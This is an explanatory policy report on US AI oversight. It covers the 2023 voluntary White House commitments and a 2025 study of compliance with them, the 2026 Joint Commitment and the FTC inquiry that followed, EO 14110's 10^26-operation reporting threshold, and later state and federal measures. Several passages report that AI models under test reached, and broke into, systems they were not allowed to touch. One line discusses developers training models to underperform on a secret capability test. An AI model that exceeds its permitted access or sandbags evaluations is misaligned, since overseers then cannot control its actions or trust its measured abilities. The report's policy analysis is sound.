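A president can ask companies for voluntary commitments without an act of Congress. On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven AI companies to the White House to announce eight commitments on safety, security and trust. Sixteen companies eventually signed, and in 2025 researchers examined what the companies had done. In September 2026 President Trump obtained a shorter set of commitments from six companies.

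### How the 2023 pledges came about

In early May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that had made generative AI widely known. By July, these four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the startup Inflection, had made voluntary commitments to the White House. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden said the commitments were "real, and they're concrete". *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House document that contained them, described them more modestly as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

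| Round | Companies |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| July 2024 | Apple |

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, hosted the second round of companies, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined after it launched its own AI features, but Elon Musk's xAI never joined.

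The companies that signed in September agreed to a slightly different text. In July, the commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Adobe or Salesforce might never build such a model, so they would have had few obligations under the July wording. Under the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the same commitments cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one at the time. Officials also added qualifications, such as that a company has to test for a danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Neither version covered GPT-4, which senators had asked about in May.

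### The eight commitments

| Group | What the companies promised | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1. Test models internally and with outside experts, looking at weapons, hacking, use of tools, self-copying and bias | Partly; the text doesn't say how much testing is enough |
| Safety | 2. Work toward sharing information about risks with governments and other companies | Partly; membership of a forum is visible, but what members tell each other usually isn't |
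| Security | 3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees | The duties are specific, but only insiders can see whether a company meets them |
| Security | 4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | Yes |
| Trust | 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images, and build tools to detect them | Yes |
| Trust | 6. Publish a report on each significant new model | Mostly |
| Trust | 7. Prioritize research on bias, privacy and other risks to society | No |
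| Trust | 8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | No |

Blumenthal's complaint that the commitments were unspecific was about half right. It is easy to check whether a company has a program that rewards people for reporting flaws. The promise to mark AI-generated content is also fairly precise, since it requires the mark to identify the service or model that made the content. But it doesn't apply to text, so a company could keep the promise without marking fake news articles.

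The seventh commitment is the vaguest. Companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, among other things, and almost any large company could probably point to something it had done for either. Under the eighth, companies agree to support research they would probably have publicized anyway.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments had never depended on Biden's executive order, so Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 did not cancel them.

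### What a breach would have to look like

Consumer protection law is the only legal backing for the voluntary commitments. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and many states have similar laws. The FTC has long treated a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that signs the commitments therefore takes on a legal risk that other companies avoid, because breaking its promises could count as deception.

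A company that signed in September 2023 might release a new chatbot a year later and publish high programming test scores, but no safety evaluations and no account of the model's limitations. That would appear to breach the sixth commitment, on public reports, but the FTC would have to prove several things.

The commitment to publish a report applies only if a new model is "overall more powerful" than the company's previous best and its public release is "significant." A company could argue that a new chatbot is better at programming but worse at writing, or that it is a cheaper model for everyday use. It might also call the release a limited preview. The text reasonably allows a company to withhold results about dangerous abilities when publishing them would be irresponsible, but nothing in it excuses leaving out the model's limitations. It also sets no deadline, so a company that is three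 weeks late can say that the report is coming.

To prove that even a clear breach of the commitment was deceptive, the FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead customers in a way that mattered to them, and most people who use a chatbot have never heard of the White House commitments. The case would be much easier if the company repeated the promise when selling the product, for instance by telling hospitals that it publishes a safety evaluation for every new model. A realistic case would therefore require a company to release an obvious flagship model, publish no report on it for months, and keep making a specific claim to customers that it publishes such reports.

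A first case of deception usually ends in an order to stop, and fines follow if the company disobeys. That is a weak punishment for a rich company, but the orders can last many years, and companies dislike them.

The third commitment, by contrast, is about as precise as anything in the text, but violations would be hard to detect. A company promises to give access to model weights only to people whose jobs require it. If it let 2,000 employees who don't need them copy the weights, customers wouldn't notice. To find out, the FTC would need an insider to complain or a reason to demand the company's internal documents.

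### How well the companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to assess from outside the companies whether they had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. The seventh commitment, for example, became four questions, one of which was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, which required a company to identify such a team publicly and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act.

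The researchers applied the rubric to all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores, which is low for yes-or-no questions, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vagueness of the commitments.

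The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average understates how well the industry's most important developers did, because it counts Apple and Adobe the same as OpenAI. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading developers, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten averaged 41.

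The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17 percent in the study's abstract and 23 percent in its detailed results. The figures differ because Palantir is counted as zero in the abstract but has full marks in the results table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws averaged 34 percent, which is harder to excuse because a company has good reason to advertise a reward it offers. Internal and external testing averaged 35 percent, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the dangers on the list.

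The highest average score was 92 percent, for marking AI-generated content, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them still averaged 84 percent.

These scores measure disclosure, so a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security might say nothing about it, with some justification, because a detailed description of its defenses would help an attacker. Except for the sixth commitment, the companies had mostly not promised to publish proof. But some of the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety.

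The study also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, although both groups had had more than 15 months to fulfill them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the early signatories' business better. If so, the high scores may mostly reflect what those companies would have done anyway. A baseline from before July 2023 would have helped, and the White House could have asked for one, but it set up no system for monitoring the pledges.

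### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The next major set of pledges followed a series of incidents in which AI models under test reached computer systems they were not supposed to touch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed such cases during 2026. On 29 September, the day he ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", Trump met the companies' leaders and signed an agreement with them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

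The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All except xAI had also signed in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the first round under Biden, did not sign this time.

The text takes up a single page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

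1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. It looks for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemicals, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
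4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Courts can enforce a constitution, but no one announced a way to enforce this agreement.

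| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and outside testing for major public releases, covering weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias | Continuous internal monitoring in training and deployment, covering hacking, biology, chemistry and alignment |
| Outside review | Independent experts help test models; rewards for people who report flaws | An independent auditor or evaluator examines the company's controls |
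| Publication | A report on each significant new model | Reports to a board committee; no duty to publish them in the accounts of the text |
| Enforcement | None in the text; possibly a deception case | None in the text; possibly a deception case |

There is no public evidence that Trump's officials worked from Biden's text, and the two are quite different. One important improvement in the 2026 agreement is that it deals better with a model that causes trouble while its developer is still testing it, as happened in 2026. The 2023 promise to test models is tied to public releases. The outside auditor is also an improvement, at least on paper, because a company either has one or doesn't. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC would have a much simpler case than the one about the missing report.

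Mascellino's account of the agreement's four layers does not mention bias, privacy, children, labels for AI-generated content, deadlines or consequences for failing an audit. An auditor could find that a company's controls do not work, and the public might never hear about it. The board committee is supposed to make the company fix the problem, but directors are more independent at some companies than at others. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, has long controlled a majority of its shareholder votes and so can replace its directors. Separately, the companies and the administration had discussed government testing in August, when they agreed on a voluntary framework. Officials did not publish the framework, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

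### The FTC inquiry

Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with the misuse of AI. Duball noticed that he did not mention the FTC. Fifteen days later, on 14 October 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI.

*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, to look for possible violations of consumer protection law. Such a demand gathers evidence before a possible lawsuit and is not an accusation.

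The request for marketing materials is the most relevant to voluntary commitments, because investigators who also have a company's internal incident reports can compare what it told customers with what it knew. They could also check the 2023 pledges or the new agreement against those reports, although no public evidence shows that the FTC is relying on either. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws, claiming that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

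On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands but would not name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day. It had warned them that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, and that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny.

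Anthropic has an interest in describing the inquiry that way, but the worry isn't absurd. The president can probably now dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House group on AI. An administration could use vague promises to pursue a company it dislikes and ignore the same conduct at a company it favors. Precise commitments would protect both the companies and the public, because both could tell when a company had broken one.

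### A bridge to law or a substitute for it

The main argument for voluntary pledges in 2023 was that binding rules would take months or years, while AI companies were already releasing new models. DWT, a law firm that advises clients on AI, wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments would provide "some measure of accountability" until rules were in place and might serve as a framework for them. Pledges also let companies try different ways of testing models before legislators settled on one, which was an advantage because testing was still an open area of research, as the commitments describe it.

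Companies that signed pledges have still asked for laws. OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework in June 2026. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that the proposal would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an idea OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". In September, Zuckerberg called the new agreement "a start". So did Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The agreement's text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

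The opposing view is that a pledge reduces the pressure to act, because legislators and the public see a ceremony and conclude that somebody has dealt with the problem. Trump's adviser David Sacks responded to the agreement by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

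Some people want pledges to replace law. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward self-regulation, but noted that it left questions open. Self-regulation can adapt faster than law, since a company can change a bad internal rule in an afternoon and Congress might need a decade. But it works best when customers can tell a careful company from a careless one, which is difficult if companies keep their audits private.

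Three years of evidence do not suggest that voluntary pledges lead to federal law. Biden's executive order followed within months and made some reporting compulsory, but it lasted less than 15 months. Congress passed nothing to replace it, and Trump went back to asking companies for promises. Congress would probably have passed no law even without the pledges, since Trump opposes new AI legislation for his own reasons and Congress was struggling to agree on technology laws long before companies signed them.

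The evidence is also discouraging about what pledges can do by themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in the 2025 study, and both later had models break into other organizations' systems. In OpenAI's case, executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier, according to a New York Times report that Basu cites. These incidents happened well after the study's cutoff, so they do not prove its scores wrong, but they show how little a good record of public disclosure can reveal about decisions inside a company.

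The administration moved beyond promises about ten days after the September ceremony. In response to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, the Super Intelligence Force announced what Curi described as an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and fix them.

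## Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report large training runs

Under the pledges of July 2023, each company decided how much to tell the government about its models. Biden made some of that reporting compulsory on 30 October 2023, when he signed EO 14110. The compulsory part takes up about one of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, and almost everything else is an instruction from the president to his own officials.

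### An order to the government

The first three of the order's 13 sections give its purpose, its eight principles and its definitions. The next eight cover safety, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and relations with other countries. *By the Numbers* (2023), an analysis from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, breaks the order into 150 separate requirements, all assigned to federal bodies. More than 50 agencies and offices led at least one. White House offices had 25 and the Commerce Department had 24.

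Of the order's 150 requirements, 21 concerned hiring and keeping people who understood AI, more than for any other topic. Biden needed these people to carry out the rest of the order. About 72 percent of the requirements had fixed deadlines, and nearly a fifth of those deadlines fell within 90 days. The Stanford researchers suspected that the deadlines were tight partly because a new president could revoke the order in January 2025.

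The order directly affected private organizations in only three ways. Biden told the commerce secretary to require developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to the government. He also told the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud companies with foreign customers, and he told agencies that pay for biological research to attach a condition to their grants. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, accordingly classifies the order as applying mainly to government.

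The order's definition of "agency" leaves out independent regulators such as the FTC, so Biden could only encourage them to act.

### What "completed" meant

The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on the order's first anniversary, reported that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than 100 actions due in the first year. That is an unusually good record for a government program, and most of it was probably real. But an action counted as completed once an agency had taken the step the order asked for, and many of the steps were small.

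The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), published 90 days after the order, had made the same claim about the first batch of deadlines. Stanford's researchers looked for public evidence of each item apart from the White House's own statement. They called a requirement "implemented" if they found enough evidence that an agency had fully carried it out, and "in progress" if the work was partial, ambiguous or needed to continue. Of the 21 requirements that were due and that the White House counted as complete, Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11 as implemented and eight as in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. The White House reported that the Transportation Department had set up a working group on AI, for example, but the researchers could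 find no trace of it outside the White House fact sheet.

Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* records that the rate improved at 180 days, when the researchers confirmed 49 of 69. Agencies may have acted even where the researchers couldn't confirm it, since some of the work was secret for good reasons. The researchers thought the administration was far more open than its predecessors had been about earlier AI orders. They last updated their tracker in June 2024, so they never checked the anniversary claim.

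The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and could ask for internal documents, reported in September 2024 that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it examined. The GAO had chosen requirements with clear deliverables, which made success more likely, and two of the 13 required officials only to "consider" something. Everything in the sample was due by the end of March 2024, but one agency finalized its framework for approving new technologies on 27 June. This seems inconsistent with the White House's description of the work as "on schedule".

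A second audit, in December 2024, was much less favorable. Biden had given agencies 90 days to assess how AI might endanger critical infrastructure such as power and water, and the White House listed the assessments as completed. The GAO confirmed that the agencies had submitted all 17 but found none adequate, because none combined an estimate of how likely an event was with an estimate of the damage it would do. Without this, agencies couldn't match their remedies to the worst risks. The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, among other things, and the GAO attributed much of the problem to incomplete guidance from the Department of Homeland Security. The department agreed to fix the guidance, but as of February 2026 it didn't expect to finish until March 2027.

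Some items on the White House's anniversary list would have existed without the order, including rules on algorithms in health records software, discrimination in health care and automated home valuations. These rules bound private companies, but they were based on older statutes, and regulators had proposed all three before Biden signed EO 14110.

### Screening orders for DNA

The order's most practical measure against engineered pathogens applied to companies that sell DNA. Laboratories usually send the sequence they need to a specialist supplier, which makes the molecule. Someone who used a chatbot to design a pathogen would still need the physical material, so suppliers are well placed to catch them. They can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

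Biden gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 180 days to write a framework for this screening, and the office published it in April 2024. Starting in 2025, agencies that fund life sciences research were to require their grant holders to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The Department of Homeland Security was to work out how to stress-test the screening, because screening that has never been tested against disguised orders may be of little use.

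The screening condition applied only to buyers using federal grants. It still gave suppliers a reason to screen, because universities buy a lot of DNA and a supplier that refused would lose their business. But privately funded buyers could still use a supplier that screened nothing, and people seeking dangerous sequences are especially unlikely to be using federal grants.

Trump still supported requiring screening, but he stalled the existing measure. On 5 May 2025, around the time the condition was to take effect, he signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave the same White House office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House again said that institutions with federal funding should have to use suppliers that screen. It also wanted suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, which would help detect a buyer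 who splits an order among several companies. The 90-day deadline passed in early August without a replacement.

### Section 4.2

The reporting duty for AI companies is in section 4.2, and it works in four steps.

1. **The power.** Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from private companies.
2. **The companies.** The duty covered any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". It also covered anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster.
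3. **The reports.** A developer had to tell the government about its current and planned training, who owned the model's weights, how it protected both from intruders, and how the model performed in red-teaming, that is, when testers deliberately tried to make it fail or do harm. An owner of a cluster had to give its location and total computing power.
4. **The triggers.** Until the commerce secretary set better technical conditions, numerical thresholds decided who had to report.

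| Subject | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Any AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

The order needs thresholds because it covers "potential" dual-use foundation models. The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on dangerous abilities, which nobody can measure before the model exists, but a company knows roughly how much computation it will use to train one.

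The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower, presumably because a model that learns only from proteins or genes can be powerful in its field at a much smaller size. It was also the first threshold that developers reached. In June 2024, the startup EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model that it said took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the threshold.

The order did not require companies to test their models. Until NIST had written its guidance on red-teaming, a developer had to report the results of any tests it had already run on biological weapons, hacking, influencing real or virtual events, and self-copying. A company that had never tested whether its model could help with a pathogen could report only that it hadn't tested for this. The Commerce Department could not stop a training run or a release because of what a company reported.

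On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. The White House called the reporting duty implemented, but Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker listed it as "in progress" because the department hadn't named the companies and the duty was supposed to be continuous. By the order's anniversary, according to the White House, companies had reported test results, training plans and computing clusters. The public never saw the reports; the Defense Production Act keeps such information confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense.

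### The draft rule of September 2024

Because a single survey did not create a continuing duty to report, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. Under the draft, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a reportable cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have to confirm this every quarter for the next seven quarters.

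The draft covered American citizens and organizations, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. It defined "company" to include universities. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich, and that answering would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15, each would spend an average of about 330 hours, or two months of one employee's time, which is a negligible expense compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

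The bureau raised the minimum link speed in its cluster test to more than 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some ordinary data centers. It also dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single building or site, so a company couldn't avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two locations. Biological models would have a separate survey.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order.

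### Foreign customers of American clouds

A foreign group that can't buy advanced chips can rent them by the hour from an American cloud company. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these companies to check the identities of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. Reports would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to do the same, and keep records of customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses.

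This part of EO 14110 rested on emergency powers over foreign transactions, not on the Defense Production Act. It extended an earlier order meant to deal with foreign hackers who rented American servers, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term.

Biden's interim trigger for these reports was narrower than the one for American developers. It covered a model only if training both required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A customer could therefore avoid being reported by using a smaller cluster for longer. Customers could also use front companies to get around identity checks, though the checks would still have made renting riskier and slower and given investigators a payment trail. The department hadn't finished this rule either when Biden left office.

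### How much computation is 10^26 operations?

A standard formula gives a good estimate for a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token the model processes during training, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust that parameter takes about four more.

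Meta published the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This model was one of the largest open-weight models in the world but reached only 38 percent of the threshold. With the same training data, a model would have needed about 1.07 trillion parameters to exceed it. The bureau wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

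The bureau's draft rule specifies that a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, even though chips usually do them together. A developer that counted the pair as one would get 1.9 × 10^25 operations for Llama, and could use twice as much computation before having to report a training run.

The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second depends on the chip and the precision of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training in 2024, can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so roughly 101,000 of them would reach the threshold. It works twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers, which lowers the count to about 50,500. Neither Biden's order nor the draft rule names a precision. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the higher speed, though a company might have argued otherwise. On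 2 September 2024, nine days before the draft came out, Elon Musk announced that xAI had switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which was about 1 percent below the threshold in 16-bit operations but nearly twice the threshold in 8-bit operations.

A cluster exactly at the threshold would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days, to carry out 10^26 operations. No real cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of that maximum, a realistic rate for a large training run, it would take 29 days.

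Meta used up to 16,384 H100s for Llama, about a sixth of the computing capacity of a reportable cluster at 16-bit precision. At the same 40 percent utilization, those chips could reach 10^26 operations in about six months. An American developer that did this would have had to report the model but not the cluster. A foreign customer who rented the same chips for six months would not have met the interim trigger for cloud reports.

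### Computation as a stand-in for danger

More computation has generally produced more capable models, and the relationship is regular enough that developers plan around it. Computation is also easy to count and hard to hide, and a company knows how much it will use before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. The threshold also exempted small companies and nearly all university laboratories. The main practical worry about Altman's licensing plan had been that it would burden them.

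It is still a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse with time because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, what took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would take about 4 × 10^24 by December 2026. The estimate is rough, but DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a striking example. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total five months earlier, yet DeepSeek-V3 did as well or better on many standard tests.

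Reasoning at run time causes a different problem, because no limit on training computation covers it. On 12 September 2024, the day after the draft rule appeared, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Its users could get better answers by letting it think for longer, which takes little computation compared with training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 50,000 tokens of reasoning from a model of Llama's size would take about 4 × 10^16 operations, a billionth of what its training took.

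The draft rule counted the extra training that teaches a model to reason, because its definition of training included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But the trigger was a single "training run" above 10^26 operations, and the draft doesn't specify whether 6 × 10^25 operations of basic training and as many again of reinforcement learning some months later would count as one run or two. It also has no provision for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, giving it some of the large model's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

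Most of these objections would defeat a rule that treated every model under 10^26 operations as safe, but they are weaker against one that only decides who has to file a report. Reporting needs a simple first filter, and a false alarm takes a company a few hundred hours of work. Missing a model is worse, but frontier developers that learned to get more out of their computation have usually bought more of it too, so the leading companies tended to stay above the threshold. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took several times 10^26 operations. The rule mostly misses models that reach similar abilities a year or so after the leaders. That is a serious gap if the worry is a pathogen, since the second model able to help make one is about as dangerous as the first.

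Everyone involved expected the computing threshold to change, but they disagreed about the direction. Altman had expected it to come down. The bureau wrote that updates might limit how many more companies had to report, which implies that it would go up. Altman was trying to hold the level of ability constant, while the bureau was trying to do the same for the number of companies. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, no single threshold can do both. A better approach is to require testing based on the amount of computation used, then base what happens next on the test results. The definition in EO 14110 was consistent with this approach, but Biden lacked the legal power to take the second step.

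### Whether the Defense Production Act went that far

The companies and their allies in Congress objected instead that the Defense Production Act had nothing to do with AI safety. Congress passed it during the Korean War to make sure industry supplied what the military needed. Critics thought Biden was using a law about supply to supervise a consumer product.

The text is on the government's side to a surprising degree. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as he finds necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, and it expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support national defense. "National defense" includes homeland security. The bureau had surveyed industries under this power for years, and its argument for adding AI ran as follows:

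1. Makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software already build AI into their products, and will want to use the most capable models.
2. The government therefore needs to know who is developing such models, and whether there will be enough of them.
3. An unreliable or easily hacked model is no use to the military, so the government also needs test results and details of security.
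4. Enemies may use similar models, so it needs to know what dangerous things the models can do.
5. Therefore it may require companies to report all of this.

The second step is hard to fault, and the cluster reports fit it well because computing power is plainly industrial capacity. The third step works for models that the military might buy. The fourth is harder to justify under the Act. The bureau's usual surveys cover matters such as employment, supply chains and research spending, whereas a question about whether a chatbot can copy itself to another computer has little to do with production. Almost any powerful product could be useful to an enemy, and if that were enough to justify reporting, a president could demand quarterly safety reports from much of the economy.

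A court might also have asked whether an open-ended reporting system counts as a "study". Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. A form for 15 companies seems unlikely to raise such a question, but AI policy as a whole might. The one-time survey was probably lawful, the quarterly rule was more doubtful, and a license based on the same Act would have been very hard to defend. No court ruled on these questions before Trump revoked the order.

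The penalties suggest that Congress did not intend the Act to police an industry like this one. A person who willfully refuses to supply information faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would not deter a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run, though the prison term might worry an executive.

### The states keep the number, and Trump uses a test

States adopted the order's threshold after the order ended. The law firm Pillsbury names California and New York among the states that regulate frontier models, and both use 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its definition of a frontier model repeats word for word the order's phrase about computing power greater than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", which is good evidence that the number came from the order. Governor Kathy Hochul signed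 New York's RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, and described it as building on California's framework.

| Measure | What brings a model in | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EO 14110 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations in training | Confidential reports to the Commerce Department |
| SB 53 (took effect January 2026) | The same, with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning added to the total | Public reports on new models; incident reports to the state; a published safety framework from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
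| RAISE Act (due to take effect January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations, with a similar revenue test | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| EO 14409 (June 2026) | Performance on a classified test of hacking ability | Voluntary early access for the government |

California closed one loophole in the federal draft. A developer must count the computation for both the original training and its own later changes, so it can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into two runs. The small chemistry firm that fine-tunes someone else's model is still exempt, because the law applies only to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

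The two states could also require companies to publish their reports, which Biden could not do because he had to present his safety rule as a study of the defense industry. The revenue test also makes the computing threshold less important, because even if 10^26 operations become cheap, the fullest duties will still fall only on large companies.

Trump's EO 14409 covers models based on their abilities instead. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations, and to set the score at which one becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency share the work, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive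 Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reported that the NSA director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials, and that a developer can ask for a ruling on a model it is still building. There is no public evidence that Trump's officials chose this test in response to the weaknesses of Biden's threshold.

A test of hacking ability would cover an efficient model that can hack but falls under the 10^26-operation threshold, and exclude a huge model that can't. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to underperform on it. But secrecy also means that a company can't work out for itself whether its model is covered, as anyone could for Llama by calculating its training compute, and outsiders can't tell whether the NSA applies the same standard to every developer. The process in that part of the order also measures only cyber abilities,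 so it could exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens, the danger Amodei had described to the Senate in 2023.

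## Government testing of AI models

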